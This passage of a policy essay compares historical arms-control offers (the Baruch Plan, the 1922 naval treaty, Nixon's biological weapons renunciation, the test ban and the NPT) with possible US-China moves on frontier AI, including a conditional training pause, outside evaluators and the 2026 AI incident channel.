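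The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, so the group wanted to spread them among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which would have similar plants of their own to fall back on. The scheme also relied on "denaturing", or adding another isotope to reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but this turned out to be technically impossible.

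The group admitted that its plan would end the United States' special position sooner, but expected the monopoly to fade within five to 20 years anyway. The United States would keep making bombs at least until the Authority existed, and would hand them over only at the end. The group left the order of the steps to the negotiators, arguing that the order could determine whether other nations accepted the system but not whether it worked.

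President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch made the plan tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority all its know-how once a system of control was working and the parties had agreed on punishments for violators. Until then it would keep its bombs, its factories and most of its secrets.

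Baruch asked for a great deal in return. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks, and its staff would have free access to every country. Permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto over the punishment of violators. Baruch added the penalties and the veto rule, but the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already proposed leaving American disarmament until last.

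Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory long before the United States disarmed, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check Soviet activities. In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to test their effect on warships, which would not have reassured the Soviet government.

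The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, so Moscow could probably have vetoed any action on their findings.

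On 30 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The plan went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The talks continued without progress until 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test.

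### Why the atomic offer failed

One explanation is the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to disclose both the progress and the deposits before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could have stopped partway, having learned a lot and given up little. A survey of mines and plants would also have given the United States a list of targets, and some American generals favoured a preventive attack.

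The order of steps matters because a state needs less trust in the other side to take a first step that risks less. Suppose a state gains *G* if both sides carry out an agreement, and loses *L* if it takes the first step and the other side then stops. If it thinks the other side will continue with probability *p*, it should take the step only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). To use invented numbers, a state with a gain of 30 and a possible loss of 90 has to be more than 75 percent sure of the other side. If the negotiators can find a smaller first step that risks a loss of only 10, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Baruch asked the Soviet government to take a step with a large possible loss when it had little trust in the United States.

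Secrecy is a related explanation. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American wartime science, had estimated three or four years, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case openly. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves, and a president who expects a long monopoly has little reason to make concessions for an early agreement.

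Secrecy also influenced public opinion. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent doubted that their country could keep it for long. Support for international control fell further in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets. Disclosure also carried risks for the United States, because it would have revealed how weak the American monopoly was. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but by the end of that year the country had about seven.

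The third explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. In the Wilson Center article, the historian David Holloway argues that the cables show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the talks closely, but do not show that they considered an agreement possible or desirable. It made sense for them to criticise the American plan and offer a reasonable-looking alternative, because this could keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. But most of these cables date from the last three months of 1946, when both sides had already hardened their positions.

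The American side was not fully committed either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that the negotiations failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Baruch also spent much of his effort on the veto, which Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would not change that. Baruch had pressed the issue so hard in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

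Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. They think an agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as a new Soviet leader or equal military strength on both sides. Stalin's resolve is the most convincing single cause, since it would have prevented an agreement even if the United States had made a better offer. But there is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and the United States never tested Stalin's resolve with an offer that required it to give something up at the start. Stalin would probably have rejected such an offer too, but the Americans would have learned more about Soviet intentions.

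### Battleships, 1921 to 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building large new battleships. A programme that Congress approved in 1916 would have given the United States the most powerful fleet in the world if Congress had kept funding it. On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington. The delegates expected a welcoming speech, but Hughes presented a detailed plan for scrapping warships, starting with American ones.

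Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time), totaling 845,740 tons. Fifteen were old and 15 were still under construction. He then told the British and Japanese delegates which of their ships he wanted scrapped. The United States would keep a fleet about equal to Britain's and considerably larger than Japan's. He also proposed that all three countries build no new capital ships for ten years.

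The table shows how much tonnage Hughes asked each country to give up, and the limits the final treaty set for its capital ships. France and Italy also joined the treaty, but Hughes's opening plan had no figures for them.

| Country | Tons to scrap under Hughes's plan | Share of the total | Treaty limit in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 45 percent | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 31 percent | 525,000 |
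| Japan | 448,928 | 24 percent | 315,000 |
| France | | | 175,000 |
| Italy | | | 175,000 |

The American offer was less generous than it looked. Nearly three quarters of the tonnage was in unfinished ships that Congress was reluctant to pay for. The United States would also give up nothing unless the others agreed, and the treaty then required all parties to scrap their ships on the same timetable. Still, Hughes had publicly committed himself to a specific sacrifice, larger than the one he asked of anyone else. Baruch never gave a comparable figure for what the United States would give up, or a date for doing so.

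Britain was deep in debt and could not afford another naval race, so it accepted equality with the United States rather than fall behind. The decision was harder for Japan. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not outbuild the United States. But many of his officers considered 70 percent of the American tonnage the minimum for Japan's safety, and Hughes was offering 60.

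Japan accepted 60 percent in return for two concessions. It kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without stronger bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting in Japanese waters. Hughes also had an advantage few negotiators have, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and he knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if he held out.

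The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, 86 days after Hughes's speech, far quicker than the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, which took about three years at best. It helped that only a few governments had to agree, that all of them wanted to save money, and that battleships were too big to build in secret, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

The Washington treaty stopped the race in capital ships but moved some of the competition to other ships. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons and did not limit their number, so the navies began to build cruisers close to that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it angered Japanese officers, who saw it as another settlement that kept their country inferior. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington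 treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The treaty was a partial success, because it saved its members the cost of a full battleship race for almost 15 years. But the unequal terms that Japan's government had accepted in 1922 became a grievance, and nothing in the treaty could keep Japan in it once new leaders cared less about the savings.

### Biological weapons, 1969

President Nixon's offer differed from the other two because he asked for nothing in exchange. On 25 November 1969, he announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons. Nixon also supported a British draft treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere.

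The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons. They work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, so military planners could not rely on them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had a reason to want every country to give up biological weapons, since they might have given much poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

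The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty banning both chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto in 1946.

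The United States had destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1973. At about the same time, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that at its height employed tens of thousands of people to work on such weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

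Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. His account may partly be an excuse, but if it is accurate, it points to a weakness in gestures that are easy to make. A leader who intended to cheat could have made the same announcement, so the Soviet Union could learn little from it about American intentions. Opening the former weapons laboratories to regular visits by Soviet scientists would have been more convincing.

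Nixon's decision was still reasonable. The United States lost little of military value, and the treaty established that no state could openly claim a right to biological weapons. But his decision does not support the idea that a rival will show restraint because the leader has, at least where the rival can cheat with little risk of being caught.

### What made an offer acceptable

Any general lesson from only three cases is tentative. The cases also differ, since the 1921 conference was between former wartime allies, while the other two offers went to a Cold War enemy. They still suggest some conditions that a good opening offer should meet.

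The leader should show early what it is willing to sacrifice. Hughes did this by naming the ships the United States would scrap. It is less clear that the leader should give anything up before the others agree. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, argues that Truman lost bargaining power in late 1945 when he committed the United States to the principle of international control without getting anything in return. Truman's commitment was also too vague to show the Soviet Union what the United States would give up. A specific offer that takes effect only if the rival reciprocates avoids both problems.

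The rival should also be able to accept its position under the agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that the United States would keep its practical experience of bomb-making even after it had shared the theory. From Moscow's point of view, the Soviet Union would have given up its own programme while the Americans still knew how to restart theirs. But Japan signed a treaty that gave it the smaller fleet, which it could accept because it was still secure in its own waters.

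This condition may be harder to meet for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state is sure it can strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious level beyond which more capability stops being useful. A country with half its rival's AI capability may therefore never feel that it has enough. Hatz reports a similar warning from Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

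Equal terms do not guarantee compliance, however. The Biological Weapons Convention put the same ban on both superpowers, and one of them broke it.

The order of disclosure and restraint matters too. In 1921 there was little to disclose, because everyone could count the ships. In 1946 the United States wanted the most sensitive Soviet information near the beginning. Vannevar Bush had suggested a gentler start in November 1945. Countries would first exchange basic science, then phase in inspections as they exchanged more practical knowledge, and only then deal with the bombs. A State Department committee made this more flexible by allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Both versions still left American disarmament until last, but they would have let the Soviet Union find out whether the Americans kept their word before taking its own largest risk.

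The Acheson-Lilienthal Report distinguishes between knowledge and physical facilities as sources of advantage. A state can hand over facilities gradually, on a schedule, but it cannot take back knowledge once it has shared it. An offer should therefore begin with steps the leader can reverse, unless the knowledge in question is safe for the rival to have.

### Possible first offers on AI

Some earlier proposals for an American first move were modest. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) thought that the world was in the "Acheson-Lilienthal age" of governing AI, when neither disarmament nor shared control was feasible in the short term. He wanted the United States to begin with norms, such as human responsibility for any decision to kill. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on a similar norm, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like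 Nixon's announcement, this required little sacrifice, since neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can easily check whether the other complies.

#### A conditional pause

A conditional pause would be the closest equivalent of Hughes's offer. The United States would announce that its companies would not start certain large training runs for a fixed period if Chinese companies did the same. The announcement would have to name the companies, the planned runs and the dates to be as specific as Hughes's offer. A promise to "slow down if others do" would be more like Truman's promise of 1945.

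How much the United States would lose depends on whether China keeps its side. If both countries stopped for three months, the American lead of six to nine months would stay about the same. If only the United States stopped, it would lose up to three months, or between a third and a half of its lead. That loss would be serious but limited, and companies could resume training as soon as the government discovered the breach. A one-year pause could use up the whole lead.

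Two problems from the naval case would be worse for AI. A foreign government could count battleships under construction, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for better tools for checking this kind of thing. If an agreement limited only the largest training runs, companies might also do as the navies did after 1922 and put more effort into what was not limited, such as better algorithms or giving existing models more computing time per problem. A short pause could tolerate some of this, but a long one would need wider limits.

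China might also object that a pause would keep it behind. A time limit would help, because the United States would be asking China to accept a delay rather than permanent inferiority. A common capability limit that China could catch up to would also help.

A company can pause its own training and make the pause conditional on what its competitors do, but it cannot promise that other American companies will stop. An agreement among them might break competition law. Only the US government could offer a pause by the whole American industry, and it would need either new legislation or the consent of every leading company. Hughes also needed the Senate to approve his treaty, but the US government already owned the ships he proposed to scrap.

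#### Shared safety methods

The United States could also offer China methods for making AI systems safer. This has an advantage over most arms control because China would benefit from using the methods. Like the United States, China does not want to lose control of its own systems, so there would be less need to check whether it used them. The methods would also reduce the danger to other countries even if China gave nothing in return.

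Some safety methods are hard to share because they reveal how a model works or how to make it more capable. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. On that evidence, an American offer should start with things like testing procedures and accounts of past accidents. Techniques that depend on the details of a particular model could come later, if at all.

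Safer technology can also encourage risk-taking. Hatz mentions a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because it leads competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This theoretical result suggests that sharing safety methods is a poor substitute for an agreement about speed, though it doesn't mean that countries should keep those methods to themselves.

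The US government could share its own testing methods and make clear which exchanges with Chinese researchers are legal under export controls. But companies have developed most of the methods for training and controlling the leading models, and the government would have little to offer without them. The companies could publish many of these methods without waiting for a treaty, though doing so would earn little credit in a negotiation if Beijing expected them to publish anyway.

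#### Outside evaluators

Letting outside evaluators work inside American laboratories would reverse the order of the Baruch Plan, because the United States would open its own facilities first and then ask its rival to follow. The evaluators could leak secrets or delay a release. The United States could end their access if the rival did nothing in return, but it could not take back what the evaluators had already learned, so the access should start with a narrow set of questions.

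Companies can take the first step themselves, as Anthropic has promised to do, but this is not yet an offer to China. The Chinese government has little reason to trust a report by American evaluators about an American company, especially if the company can choose the evaluators or withhold their findings. Similarly, Soviet officials saw little protection in an international authority that they expected the United States to dominate.

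The access could become more convincing in stages. The companies might begin by publishing the evaluators' main findings in full, including unfavourable ones. Experts from countries that both governments trust could then join the teams and check a few agreed facts, such as whether a company tested a model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally. Chinese laboratories would accept similar teams before either side allowed the other's experts in. No stage would require access to model weights, and each side would see how the other behaved before taking a larger risk.

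Private companies could carry out only the early part of this sequence. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so the government might have to authorise some foreign experts. Only the two governments could make access to American laboratories conditional on access to Chinese ones. A company that waited for reciprocity before admitting any evaluators would lose the safety benefit at home, so it makes sense to attach conditions only to foreign participation.

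Outside evaluation is the best of these offers to begin with. It would not require the United States to give up any of its lead, and the evaluators could help develop the methods that a pause would need. But it would not hold China's interest for long, because China would gain information without improving its position. Amodei's proposal to coordinate on safety while keeping export controls in place has the same weakness. It spares the United States a concession that would be hard to undo, since chips already in China are unlikely to come back. But China would have to accept restraint while the United States kept its greatest advantage, and the Soviet Union objected to a similar arrangement in 1946. A conditional pause would give China more, if the president had secured the companies' agreement or the legal power to stop their training runs before making the offer.

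## Bringing in the main rival

An American offer on frontier AI achieves little unless China accepts it, because no other country is close enough to overtake the United States. The United States proposed much of what is in the nuclear agreements of the 1960s, which supporters of American leadership often cite as evidence that a determined leader can persuade other countries to follow. But it negotiated each of those agreements with the Soviet Union, and the two governments presented the most important one, the NPT, to other countries as a joint text.

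### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his coded reports to Moscow by commercial telegraph. He later recalled handing them to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

The hotline agreement that followed in June 1963 was short and mostly technical. It specified a cable route from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. The two sides exchanged teleprinters so each could print the other's alphabet. The leaders would write rather than speak, which left time for translation and thought. The link opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing, and its operators tested it every hour.

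Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

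The Partial Test Ban Treaty took much longer to negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, but could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would allow two or three.

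Kennedy made a limited first move on 10 June 1963 by announcing that the United States would hold no more tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests, and later that month negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting fallout from the air, so neither had to admit inspectors.

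By later estimates, the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The Soviet government could still accept the ban because the ban did not freeze this gap. The Soviet Union went on testing underground and building weapons, and by the end of the 1970s it had the larger arsenal.

To reach agreement, states settled for a treaty that did little to slow the arms race. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests ever held were underground, and most of those took place after 1963. The ban greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which probably also weakened the pressure for a complete ban. States did not sign a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

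### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By 1973 only China and Israel had done so.

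The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, since some 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the war with Nazi Germany. The United States already kept several thousand warheads in Western Europe and had trained allied forces to deliver some of them in wartime. In the early 1960s it also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Washington intended the fleet to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own, but Moscow saw it as a first step towards a German bomb.

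This quarrel held up the treaty. The American draft of August 1965 prohibited the nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to individual states that had none. It allowed a shared NATO force, provided that the force did not increase the number of states or organisations able to use nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet draft, a month later, prohibited giving the weapons to groups of states as well. It also barred soldiers of non-nuclear states from controlling them, even under alliance command.

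By then the fleet had little support. France opposed it, Britain was unenthusiastic, and Johnson had stopped pressing for it in December 1964. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons seem more urgent. In December 1966 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany and other allies could discuss nuclear strategy without having nuclear weapons of their own.

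Over the same autumn, American and Soviet diplomats worked out a compromise. The nuclear powers would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". This met the main Soviet demand by ruling out a jointly owned fleet. But the text did not mention consultation among allies, or American warheads kept in allied countries under U.S. control. The United States told its allies that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and it showed this interpretation to Soviet officials, who did not contest it. Each side kept what it valued most and gave up little, because the United States had nearly abandoned the fleet anyway and the Soviet Union could not have stopped the allied arrangements.

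On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations, which jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, submitted separate but identical drafts. They left the article on safeguards blank until January 1968 because they had not agreed who would inspect the members of Euratom, Western Europe's atomic energy community. Other governments then obtained further changes, and on 1 July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the treaty's three sponsors, signed it with 59 other states.

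The superpowers negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and Soviet-made missiles were shooting them down. The talks continued after Kennedy's assassination and Khrushchev's removal from power. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, seven weeks after the signing, delayed the US Senate's approval until March 1969 but did not end the agreement.

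### Whether the treaty was collusion

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the NPT was mainly collusion between the superpowers, rather than the bargain among all its members that the usual account describes. Each superpower lost influence when another state, even an ally, acquired the bomb, because a nuclear-armed state needs less protection and is harder to coerce. But each might be tempted to tolerate a friend's bomb if it would hurt the other superpower more. On this view, the treaty worked because both agreed to restrain their own side and to put pressure on states that held out.

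A simple calculation, much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model, shows when such collusion can last. Suppose a superpower gains *g* in every period in which its ally has the bomb, and loses *d* in every period in which its rival's ally has one, with *d* larger than *g*. If both restrain their allies, neither gains or loses. If one cheats, it gains *g* per period until the rival responds in kind, and after that it loses *d* − *g* per period. Let δ be the value a government places on the next period relative to the present one. If the rival responds after one period, restraint is the better choice when δ ≥ *g*/*d*. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 50, δ must be at least 0.4. If the rival takes three periods to notice and respond, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ *g*/*d*, and δ must be at least 0.74. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain when cheating gains little and the rival can detect it quickly.

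The treaty's history supports Coe and Vaynman. The superpowers settled its central articles in private, then presented them to everyone else. They also enforced it on their own allies. According to Asterisk, after India's nuclear test in 1974 the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact.

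The superpowers sometimes worked together against other countries as well. In August 1977 Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to carry out a test. This exchange would be hard to explain if each superpower had cared only about embarrassing the other.

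Other evidence fits the theory less well. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, first proposed such a treaty in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961, years before the superpowers agreed on a text. Smaller states also changed the text. Italy, for example, helped limit the treaty's initial term to 25 years, which gave members a chance to reconsider.

The superpowers also passed up some chances to collude. In July 1963 Kennedy instructed his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme, or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, although his alliance with China had already broken down. In 1969 President Nixon stopped pressing Israel to give up its undeclared nuclear weapons.

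Collusion does more to explain how the treaty was made than why so many states have kept to it. Carl Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided they did not need the bomb. He also argues that a norm against acquiring it may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. Superpower pressure was one of the costs, but countries such as Ireland needed no pressure to forgo the bomb.

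The treaty also required little of the superpowers, whose promise to negotiate towards disarmament had no deadline. According to Asterisk, they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. So two rivals can evidently agree to keep a technology from others while racing each other to build more of it.

### American help with nuclear safety

Rivals can also cooperate to make dangerous technology safer. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines American efforts to do this with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state has good reason to want its enemy's weapons to be safe, since an accidental or unauthorised launch could start a war. Yet the United States has helped some rivals and refused others. Ding found that complex technologies take more trust to share, which helps to explain why.

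The simplest case was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. The idea was easy to convey without American scientists visiting Soviet laboratories or discussing the inside of a warhead. Soviet engineers later developed their own locks, though it is hard to know how much the speech influenced them.

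More advanced safety devices are part of the weapon's design, so an engineer who explains them may reveal how the weapon works. He may also need to know how the other side's weapon works to give useful advice. Sharing such details was out of the question during most of the Cold War.

Russia became a possible partner after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other, and their scientists soon began joint experiments in basic physics. The United States supplied armoured blankets, strong containers and better rail cars for transporting warheads, as well as equipment for guarding nuclear material. In December 1994, after the scientists had worked together for two years, the governments signed an agreement allowing them to exchange information on the safety and security of the warheads themselves. Russia ended most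 of the cooperation in 2014, after its annexation of Crimea, but the fences and containers remained.

The United States shared less with China. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration refused in the early 1990s to share its nuclear weapon locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. American and Chinese laboratories did begin to cooperate on the simpler task of guarding and counting nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in July 1998. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the programme stopped.

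A competing explanation is that political relations decided everything. Russia in 1992 was weak and friendly, and both governments feared that poorly guarded weapons would fall into the wrong hands. But politics alone doesn't explain why the United States was willing to tell the Soviet Union about locks only two months after the Cuban missile crisis, or why it helped China guard nuclear material while refusing to share the locks. By the 1990s the locks were far more sophisticated than the ones McNaughton had described, which made them harder to share.

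### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but announced no agreement. Six months later, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently, according to a White House statement reproduced in Pravda's Slovak news report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. It was unclear at the time whether more talks would follow.

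Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda as part of a broader effort to steady relations. He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Specialists based in the United States were more cautious, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

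Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and they expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks.

The first session took place in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who placed the dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This arrangement gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials. It also puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs and investment, so a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

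At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". The presidents still agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for governments to warn each other of dangerous AI events. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

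The two governments described the result in nearly the same words but used different terms for the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry announced a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in or before November.

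Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it would know when to warn the other. The two would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.

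Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would limit the channel to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction matters because a government that receives a warning has to decide whether the event was really an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that it is unclear how either side would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

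On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for the next meeting. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Ding's evidence suggests that such exchanges should begin with testing methods.

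Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, but mentions no agreement on military AI.

Bessent gave the American version in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The White House had published no account of the meeting when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* went to press. Xi's words about human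 control are compatible with Bessent's claim but much more general. Only the American side has described the agreement, so the description is weak evidence of what China accepted.

Even Bessent's version leaves the main terms undefined. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in some sense, but may exercise little judgment.

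It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks mention an officials' session under the new dialogue. The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### How close this comes to 1963 or 1968

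The table compares the three nuclear agreements with the two American-Chinese arrangements on AI.

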